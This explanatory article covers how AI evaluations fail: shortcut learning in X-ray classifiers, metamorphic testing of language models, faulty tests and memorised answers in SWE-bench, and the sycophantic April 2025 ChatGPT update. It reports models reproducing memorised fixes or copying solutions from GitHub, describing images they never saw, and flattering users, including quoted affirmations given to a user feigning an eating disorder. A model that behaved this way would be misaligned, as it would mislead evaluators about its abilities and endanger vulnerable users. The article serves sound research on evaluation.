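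When the images were replaced, GPT-5 chose the new answer about half the time, so it was making some use of the image. A model that ignored the images would have kept giving its old answers, nearly all of which were now wrong. Gu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the results as a sign that models depend on learned pairings of pictures and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read.

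*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) extended the removal test to four leading models and six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. This ratio makes the problem look worse than it is because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, and a model that got 70% of them right with images would keep about 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random.

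Their other experiment does not have this weakness. They trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the "A" in the corner of the X-ray, the wording of the questions predicted the answers in both the training set and the held-out set.

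Asadi and colleagues propose discarding every question that any of the models being compared can answer without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On the one about microscope images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter probably overcorrects, since it also discards questions that a model got right by luck and keeps those whose wording misleads it. The researchers recommend using the filtered scores only to rank the models used in the filtering.

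A more careful test always supplies an image and controls what it shows. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a given abnormality was present, then swapped in another patient's X-ray. A system that reads the image should keep its answer if the new patient has the same condition and change it if the new patient differs on that condition.

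Four systems passed in part. They changed 48–60% of their correct answers when the condition differed and 18–26% when it was the same. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed about 15% of its correct answers when the condition differed and 14% when it was the same, so its answers depended on the image but not on the disease. A text-only model scored 55.3% on the full set of 2,548 questions, higher than both LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B. On a subset in which every abnormality was present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, higher than all the multimodal models that used the image. Always answering "yes" would have scored 100% on that subset.

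The researchers also covered the area where a radiologist had marked the abnormality. This changed 6–34% of correct answers in the four systems that used the image, compared with 1–10% when they covered an area of the same size in a corner. The evidence in the marked area mattered, but most correct answers stayed the same without it. Some of those answers may have relied on signs of disease elsewhere in the image, since an X-ray could have more than one marked area and the researchers covered one at a time.

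### Remedies

External tests are the usual remedy. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, a review of imaging models for cancer, calls independent validation at several centres the "non-negotiable minimum standard". A classifier that fails such a test needs more work, but one that passes may still rely on shortcuts that work at more than one hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks had AUCs of at least 0.949 even on the other dataset. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, recognising men can improve a classifier's score in either. Shortcuts may therefore also account for part of the external AUC of 0.70 to 0.76.

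Better data collection deals with the cause. Ideally, sick and healthy patients would come from the same hospitals in the same months, and their images would be taken and processed in the same way. The Spanish dataset came closer to this than the first one, but classifiers trained on it still did badly elsewhere. Developers can't easily repair the data afterwards. Some methods train a model to ignore which source an image came from, but if all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, ignoring the source means ignoring the label as well. DeGrave and colleagues ask dataset makers to publish details of patients, hospitals and image processing. If the first dataset had come with a sentence stating that its positive and negative images had separate origins, a careful reader would have seen the problem before anyone trained a model.

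Developers can also check the data directly for shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built detectors for differences in sharpness and contrast. If a detector separates positive from negative images with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset from computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, such as a difference in how patients stood.

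Stress tests have the same limitation. Researchers have to suspect that a classifier relies on the side markers before they think to swap them, and a classifier that passes many such tests may still rely on something nobody thought to change. Removing the whole image requires no such guess, but it cannot reveal shortcuts inside the image, which is where all the shortcuts in the COVID-19 classifiers were.

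Saliency maps can suggest what to test, and they led DeGrave and colleagues to examine the markers and shoulders. But a map shows where a classifier is sensitive, not what it responds to there. If a map highlights the lungs, the classifier might have found signs of infection, or it might be responding to how sharp the lung tissue looks. A difference in sharpness affects the whole image, so the map has no single spot to highlight. A reassuring map is weaker evidence than one that highlights a letter in the corner, and even that finding needed the swap experiment to confirm it.

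Multimodal models can also explain their answers in words, but these explanations are even less reliable. When Asadi and colleagues asked leading models about images without providing them, the models described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing doubt.

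## Text classifiers tested by changing their inputs

A sentiment classifier labels a text, such as a customer's message to an airline, as positive, negative or neutral. The X-ray researchers had a stored diagnosis for every image, but companies run sentiment classifiers on messages that nobody has labelled. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) argues that hiring people to label enough messages is often not feasible, since gaining confidence in a language model can take millions of test inputs. A team that builds its product on a ready-made model also needs little labelled data for training, so it usually has none for testing.

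### Relations between outputs

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test programs without knowing the right answers. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*. A tester can swap the two points and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault.

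This is called metamorphic testing, and the rule that connects the outputs is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as follows for a program *f*:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

*R*ᵢ is a relation between the inputs and *R*ₒ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. A test reports a violation when *R*ᵢ holds and *R*ₒ does not. For the route program, *R*ᵢ is "the second input swaps the start and end of the first" and *R*ₒ is "the distances are equal".

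For a language model, *R*ᵢ might be "the second text is a paraphrase of the first" and *R*ₒ "the answers are the same". In one test by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4 had to judge whether a description of a man implied that he was performing. It answered that the description left this open, but when they paraphrased the input, it answered that the man was performing. A tester can tell that one of the two answers is wrong without having a label.

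### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea to language in CheckList, a testing method that comes with free software. The tester starts from a list of abilities, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and writes up to three types of test for each.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences whose labels the tester already knows, so it is not a metamorphic test. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment score more positive. In the last two types, small movements don't count as failures. An invariance test fails only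 if the label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1.

Testers can produce many sentences at once from a template. One template for negation is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", and the software fills each slot from a list. Two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service") give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, and the right label for all of them is "negative". If a classifier labels the six sentences with "didn't" correctly but labels the six with "can't say I" positive, its failure rate is 6/12, or 50%.

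With longer lists, Ribeiro and colleagues measured a failure rate of 76.4% for Google's commercial classifier on this template. The rate depends on the lists. If the tester in the small example adds "wouldn't say I" and the classifier gets those sentences wrong too, the rate for the same classifier rises to 12/18, or 67%. The rate shows that the classifier has a serious problem with negation, but it does not estimate how often the classifier will mislabel customers' messages.

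The researchers tested three commercial classifiers and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that they had trained on film reviews. The table gives some of the failure rates, in percent. The last three rows are minimum functionality tests and are each labelled with one sentence from the test.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
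| Invariance: swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

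BERT and RoBERTa had scored 92.7% and 94.8% on the standard benchmark of film reviews, and nearly as well (91.5% and 93.9%) on the benchmark sentences that contained a negation. A developer who looked only at those scores would have concluded that BERT could handle negation. Many of the benchmark sentences presumably contain other clues to the reviewer's opinion, whereas the template sentences depend on the negation alone.

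The commercial products had been tested more than most research models. Microsoft's team used public benchmarks and its own, including one for negation, and added new examples after customers reported faults. Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team to a five-hour session without showing it the tests they had already written. The team thought of about 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and found many faults it had not known about.

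In a second study, 18 practitioners had two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. The six who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 faults that they rated as worth fixing. The six who received the list of abilities found 5.5, and the six who received both the list and the template software found 6.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from the list. The groups were small. Everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study does not show how useful people find the two metamorphic types.

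### Tests of large language models

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks. They ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, in about 561,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests reported a violation, and GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%. Rates for single relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

Many of these violations were false alarms. The researchers checked more than 900 by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software used in the study, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was a change to the input that altered its meaning too much or too little. In one case, the software that added spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile.

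Chance also affects the results, because a model's answers vary from run to run. When Cho and colleagues repeated 99,099 tests that had shown a violation, only 28% showed one in all ten runs, and 38% showed one in five or fewer.

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced the false alarms by taking its relations from formal logic. "All birds can fly" is logically equivalent to "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", so replacing one with the other cannot change what follows from it. The researchers rewrote logic problems in 20 such ways and gave 3,091 pairs of problems to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models gave inconsistent answers to between 21% and 29% of the pairs. Replacing meaningful words with abstract symbols caused inconsistent answers in 33% of cases on average, and rearranging the premises did so in 16%.

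In a sample of 360 violations, Zhou and colleagues found five false alarms, or 1.4%. The true figure may be higher, because another language model screened the sample first and people checked only the 54 cases it flagged. Even so, the gap between this rate and the 38% in the earlier study suggests that the false alarm rate depends heavily on how precisely a tester can control the change to the input.

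A relation can also test a whole product instead of the model inside it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, uploaded the same medical, financial and other cases to four commercial document services as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV files. In 48,000 runs, the decision differed between at least two formats in 41% of cases. Some of these differences reflect instability rather than format, since on one measure only 11% of CSV cases got the same decision in three identical runs. But accuracy also varied by format, averaging 93% for plain text and 68% for CSV on one set of cases.

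Average accuracy can hide such differences. The service built on Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 55.4% of medical exam questions correctly from Markdown files and 57.2% from JSON files, but its answers differed between the two formats for 16% of the questions. The averages were close because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

### What a violation and a pass show

If the relation is valid and the input was changed correctly, a violation proves that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested a small classifier on about 200 sentences. One came from a review complaining that a film's "ambitions far exceed the abilities" of its makers. The classifier labelled it positive, then labelled it negative when a letter was removed from "exceed". The test recorded this as a failure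 to handle typing errors, although the negative label was the better one.

The same study shows why the condition about the input matters. The classifier changed its label for only 28.5% of the sentences to which the researchers added a negation, which suggests that it largely ignores the word "not". But they inserted the word by simple rules, and one result was "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence". The right label for that sentence is unclear, so some of the failures may be due to faulty test sentences rather than the classifier.

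A pass is weaker evidence than a violation, because it shows only that the outputs are consistent. A program that labels every text "positive" passes every invariance test, though it would fail a directional test that requires the label to change. The hospital risk score that underrated Black patients' needs did not use race as an input, so it would have passed a test that changed only a patient's recorded race.

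Cho and colleagues used labeled test data, so they could check whether the model's answers were correct. The relation held in about 80% of their tests, but in a third of those the model's answer to the original question was wrong. Some of these errors may arise because free-form answers are hard to compare, but the share was still 28% on the task where the model chose one of three fixed answers.

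Terragni suggests that developers rerun their relations whenever they change a model or its instructions, and check whether the failure rate rises. Results from Zhou and colleagues show how this check could mislead developers. The table compares DeepSeek Reasoner's answers to the pairs of logic problems with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| Result | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
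|---|---|---|
| Original problem answered correctly | 61.8% | 72.4% |
| Both versions answered correctly | 49.9% | 56.7% |
| Answers differ (a violation) | 20.7% | 29.4% |
| Same wrong answer to both versions | 29.4% | 13.9% |

The instruction made the model more accurate, but violations rose by almost nine percentage points because many consistent errors became inconsistent. A developer without labels would have seen only the third row and might have dropped the instruction. A rising failure rate is a good reason to investigate, but developers need at least some labelled examples to tell whether the model has got worse.

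### Who chooses the relations

Testers have to decide which changes to an input should affect the output. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls this the method's perennial weakness, because people usually guess these relations, extract them from existing material or crowd-source them, and may get them wrong. A relation that holds for one task can also fail for another. For example, replacing "great" with "superb" should not change the answer to most factual questions, but it may reasonably raise a sentiment score.

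Logic and mathematics supply relations that are certain to hold, but only for problems that people can state formally. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) instead derives its tests from the safety claims in a model's own documentation. This lets outsiders check a developer's claims, although a developer can avoid a test by not making the claim. In *SANE* (2026), AI agents propose relations for testing models that grade other models' work. A proposed relation is accepted only if most of a sample of its test cases are valid.

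Choosing a relation can also mean deciding what the system should do. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a service had to choose which of two patients should receive care first. It found no medical reason to prefer either when given their records as a text file, but when given the same records as a CSV file, it chose one based on details such as their jobs. A tester who requires the decision to stay the same when only the jobs change is making a judgement about fairness that cannot be derived from the unlabelled data.

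### Open-ended answers

Two labels are easy to compare, but when the outputs are sentences, the tester needs a way to decide whether they agree. Cho and colleagues used a small language model that scores how similar two texts are. A pair of outputs passed if it scored above 0.8 where the relation required equivalent answers, or below 0.4 where it required different ones. They had chosen these thresholds in a trial, accepting that they would miss a quarter of the real faults to reduce false alarms.

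False alarms remained common. In question answering, 31% of them arose because the software did not recognise that two answers both meant "unknown". The software would also report a violation if a model answered "son" one time and "successor" another when asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, though both answers could be correct. As Terragni notes, the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle", so its mistakes look like the model's. Using a larger language model as the grader changes which mistakes occur, but the grader still needs testing.

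Zhang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by asking each service for a decision in a fixed form and a list of the facts behind it. Software sorted the facts into categories, such as age or symptoms, and measured how much the lists overlapped. In 25% of cases, the listed facts changed substantially with the file format. In over a third of those cases the decision stayed the same, so a test of decisions alone would have missed the change. This approach suits tasks that end in a decision, but not requests for essays or advice. Terragni expects code to be easier to compare than prose, because a tester can run it and see whether it works.

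## A coding benchmark whose tests and answers both failed

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, uses automatic tests as its oracle to measure how well language models repair real software. In August 2024 OpenAI released a screened version called SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies soon quoted scores on it when they launched new models. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, after finding that many of its tests rejected correct solutions and that leading models had seen some of the answers during training.

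### How a task is built and scored

Each task comes from one of 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Their code and its history are on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss changes. For each task, a user had reported a fault or asked for a feature in a post called an issue. A programmer then submitted a change that resolved it (a pull request, or PR), along with tests of the new behaviour. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from just before that change, and has to edit the files. It does not see the tests or the programmer's change, which serves as the reference solution.

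Each task has two groups of tests. The first group checks whether the model has fixed the fault, using tests that fail on the old code and pass on the reference solution. Tests in the second group pass on both versions, so they show whether the model has broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

The programmers wrote the first group of tests to check their own change, so they had no reason to make the tests fair to other solutions or thorough enough to catch other people's mistakes.

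### The screening in 2024

OpenAI used SWE-bench in its safety assessments to help measure how much a model could do without supervision, so if the benchmark understated a model's ability, it could hide a risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a nearly impossible task, based on a report that an option in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, had no effect. To pass, a solution had to display a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

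OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any one developer rated it 2 or more on either question. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other faults, and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

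The best score for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came because the new one had a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose when OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the removed tasks had been unfair.

The reviewers had no rating for the opposite error, a test that accepts a wrong solution. They could only mention it in a comment.

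### Tests that reject good work

By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail of the reference solution that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that wasn't in the task description, and another 5.1% had other problems.

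One task, from the Python code analyser pylint, was to make a diagram-drawing tool show the type of each value, such as text or a number. The programmer who resolved the original issue wrote a helper function named "get_annotation", and the tests load that function by name. A solution whose function does the same job under another name fails before the tests check any diagrams.

In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change had resolved three issues. The task description included only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

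OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with, which are more likely to have faulty tests, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It does allow a rough estimate of the highest possible score. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, a model that relied on the description could score at most 83.6%, even if it programmed perfectly. The best models were already scoring close to that.

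### Tests that accept bad work

A test can also be too loose. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from a later benchmark of the same design that asked for a cache, which stores recent results so that a program need not compute them again. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that stores nothing passes.

To measure how often wrong solutions pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, Yu, Cao and colleagues used language models to write extra tests (*SWE-ABS*, 2026). They first added tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. They then had a model write subtly wrong solutions that still passed, and added tests to catch those. The 30 leading systems had produced 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of them, about one in five, failed the stronger ones. The top system's score fell from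 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), had found only 169 wrong solutions among those marked as passing, but correcting those results changed 24.4% of the rankings.

Some of Yu and colleagues' rejections are debatable. Their main example is a request to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The original test used only a text password. Twenty-five solutions passed it but fail when the password is stored as a number, which the reference solution converts to text. The request, as they summarise it, does not mention numbers, so an engineer might object that the new test checks for something unstated, the same fault that OpenAI found in the original tests. The researchers did loosen tests that were tied too closely to the reference solution, but the true share of wrong solutions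 may still be somewhat below one in five.

Narrow tests lower the score and loose tests raise it, so the two errors can hide each other. Suppose a model correctly fixes 70 out of 100 issues. If narrow tests reject 10 of those fixes and loose tests accept 12 of the 30 wrong ones, the model scores 72%. That is close to the true 70%, but one in six of the solutions marked as correct is wrong, which would matter more than the score to somebody who wanted to use the model's code.

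### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Code that works may still be unusable if it is hard to read or ignores a project's conventions. Maintainers decide what goes into an open-source project. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by AI. The changes covered 95 tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

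The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had actually merged, or adopted. They accepted only 68%, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the score from the automatic tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Some rejected changes did not fix the issue, which confirms that the tests let wrong solutions through. Others damaged other parts of the project or were badly written. Even a perfect test of behaviour would not catch bad writing, because it does not measure whether the next programmer can understand the code.

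The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after comments. METR does not conclude that models cannot write code that maintainers would accept. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better.

METR also showed the maintainers 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in more than half of the tasks it covered. Both results can be right, because OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 tended to fail and checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had done so. A model can fail an unfair test with a solution that was wrong anyway. Neither sample was random, so neither figure gives the error rate for the benchmark as a whole.

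### Answers in the training data

Everything in SWE-bench was on the public web before the benchmark existed, and OpenAI warned in 2024 that the internet text used to train models probably included some of it. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) list three ways in which test material gets into training data. Developers may collect the published test set along with the rest of the web. They may collect the material the test set was built from, such as the Wikipedia articles behind a reading test or the code behind SWE-bench. Or a company may store the questions that people send to its model during testing and train a later model on them.

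OpenAI first noticed signs of this when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that auditors had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a setting named "edit_only", which the task description does not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a setting in about version 4.1.

The faulty tests and the exposed answers compound each other. A test that requires a name the description doesn't state should fail every model, but a model that has memorized the project's later history passes it. Suppose two models can each solve 70% of the tasks from the description alone, and one has also memorized the answers to another 5%. That model scores five points higher on the leaderboard, although it is no better at fixing software. More tasks from the same projects would probably reproduce the lead. Readers need to know what each model was trained on to interpret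 the lead, but even that isn't enough. A model that has seen a fix may still be able to work it out unaided, and only a test on unseen tasks can establish whether it can.

OpenAI then looked for memorised answers more systematically. For every task, it gave GPT-5 the description, tests and reference solution, and 15 turns to draw out what another model had memorised. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model being tested. OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and for certain tasks all three reproduced specific details of the description or the solution.

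Some of the published examples are stronger evidence of memorisation than others. Gemini received only a task's identifier and wrote out the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 received a hint that mentioned a missing username. It produced the exact condition in the reference solution, which also covers a missing password, but placed it a few lines too early. Claude quoted word for word some lines that a fix had deleted. Those lines were in the project's public code before the fix, so Claude may have remembered the old code without having seen the solution. OpenAI did not publish a count of memorised tasks, so readers cannot subtract the effect of memorisation from the scores.

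### Searching the training data for test questions

A developer has the training data and can search it. The usual method compares n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words. A text of *L* words contains *L* − *n* + 1 n-grams, and the developer counts how many also occur in the training data. Instead of words, developers often use tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI compared characters for GPT-4.

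This invented test item has 13 words: "The login page should not query the database when the username is empty." It contains nine five-word sequences and five nine-word sequences. The table shows how many of them a search would find if the training data contained each of the sentences listed.

| Sentence in the training data | Five-word sequences found (of 9) | Nine-word sequences found (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
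| An exact copy | 9 | 5 |
| "The login page should not search the database when the username is empty." | 4 | 0 |
| "The search page should not query the database when the cache is full." | 4 | 0 |
| "If nobody has typed a username, leave the database alone." | 0 | 0 |
| "Die Anmeldeseite sollte die Datenbank nicht abfragen, wenn der Benutzername leer ist." | 0 | 0 |

The search finds the exact copy at either length. A copy with one word changed gets the same result as a sentence about a different fault with similar phrasing, so no threshold can separate them. Long sequences miss copies with small edits, and shortening them causes false alarms on stock phrases.

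The paraphrase and the German translation share no sequence with the test item, so the search counts them as unrelated. Yet a model could learn from them what the login page should do. If the German web page also gave the fix in Python, the model could learn that too. Some researchers therefore compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words, or ask a language model whether two texts match. These methods catch more, but a developer then has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match.

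A match also needs interpreting. Zhang and colleagues found that a large public training set contained the phrase "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list", a standard opening for questions in the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The phrase reveals no answers, but it suggests that the training set contains questions of the same type. Practice on similar questions may be legitimate preparation, so the researchers prefer the neutral word "overlap" to "contamination".

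Outsiders who lack the training data can only prompt the model or study the probabilities it assigns to words. These membership tests are less reliable than searching the data itself, and a developer can defeat some of them by training the model not to reveal its data.

### Fresh and private tests

Test makers can also try to keep the questions out of the training data by using material produced after the developer collected that data. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it reported strong results on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. Someone then tried the model on ten problems from before 2021, which it solved, and on more recent ones, which it all failed. A new test only works for a while, because the next model's training data will include it. Some test makers keep adding new questions, but that costs money and makes scores from different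 years hard to compare.

Private tests stay off the web, so they remain useful for longer, but outsiders have to trust whoever owns them. As a compromise, some test makers publish their questions with a canary string, a unique marker that developers can search for to remove the test from their training data. This fails when someone copies a question without the marker.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less evidence of memorised answers. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too and withdrew the recommendation. This time the reviewers also looked for loose tests and named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

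Dan and colleagues have since repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. That is well over 30%, partly because about half of the 480 had faults in the grading software or its set-up. When a description left out something the tests required, the engineers added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task using only the new description. The best system scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks.

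The repairs also addressed models that pass the tests without doing the task. A leading model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the original tasks that it solved. After Dan and colleagues blocked access to the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Some of the 114 losses may reflect ordinary variation between runs, but probably not most of them. Blocking the site doesn't stop a model from reproducing solutions it learned in training, and the fixes were public before any of these models existed. The score of 99.4% therefore shows that current systems can produce nearly all of the fixes, but not how many they remembered.

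Newly written tasks avoid some of this. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for real projects, only 24 of which have been published. Before release, Pigott checked that the reference solution to each task earned full marks and that a change with no effect earned nothing. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader also had to classify other solutions correctly. Some were correct but unlike the reference, to expose tests that were too narrow, and others were lazy or written to fool the grader, to expose tests that were too loose. The best model scored 67.3%. The gap between that and 99.4% does not measure memorisation, because Pigott gave partial credit and selected tasks that current models found hard.

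### What developers disclose about overlap

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues examined the leading models of 30 developers, all of whom had published scores on public tests. Nine had disclosed enough for readers to judge how much the training data overlapped with the tests. Four had released their training data, and five had published overlap figures and explained their method. Three of the nine disclosed this only after the researchers contacted them.

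Developers' disclosures have changed since then, though readers can't always use them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the model's SWE-Bench Pro score with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, it said in a footnote that its checks had flagged a subset of the problems. Both companies still published the scores. Such warnings are better than silence, but they don't specify how many answers may have been memorised, so readers cannot correct the scores. To check a developer's figure, outsiders would need at least the yes-or-no access to training data that Shen and colleagues describe.

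Companies have also begun to report results on their own tests. The GPT-5.5 announcement included a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for the previous model, but no information about what the benchmark contained or who had reviewed it. Keeping tasks private reduces the risk that they overlap with the training data, but outsiders can't examine either the training data or the test in this case.

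Ganhotra proposes publishing every score with the results of a task review, a list of requirements that the tests assume but the descriptions omit, and an account of the checks for leaked answers. Where part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer would report a second score on that part. If a model scored 80% on all the tasks and 78% on those with no sign of overlap, memorised answers would seem to matter little, as long as the clean tasks were about as hard as the others. The second score would depend on how the developer searched for overlap, because a task that appeared in the training data only as a paraphrase or translation would still count as clean.

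## A ChatGPT update that passed OpenAI's tests and was withdrawn

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with an updated version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Unlike SWE-bench, whose tests gave wrong results, OpenAI's checks failed because none of them measured flattery.

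### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. The company fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples of ideal replies, then applies reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure whether a reply is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

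The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose training uses one signal for quality and one for user approval, and approval has weight *w*. A user describes a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Their total rewards are:

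Frank: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

Flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering reply scores higher than the frank one once *w* exceeds 0.375. If *w* starts at 0.2 and two changes each raise it by 0.1, either change alone brings *w* only to 0.3. The frank reply still scores higher there, so a team that tests the changes one at a time would see nothing wrong. Both changes together bring *w* to 0.4, and training starts to favour flattery.

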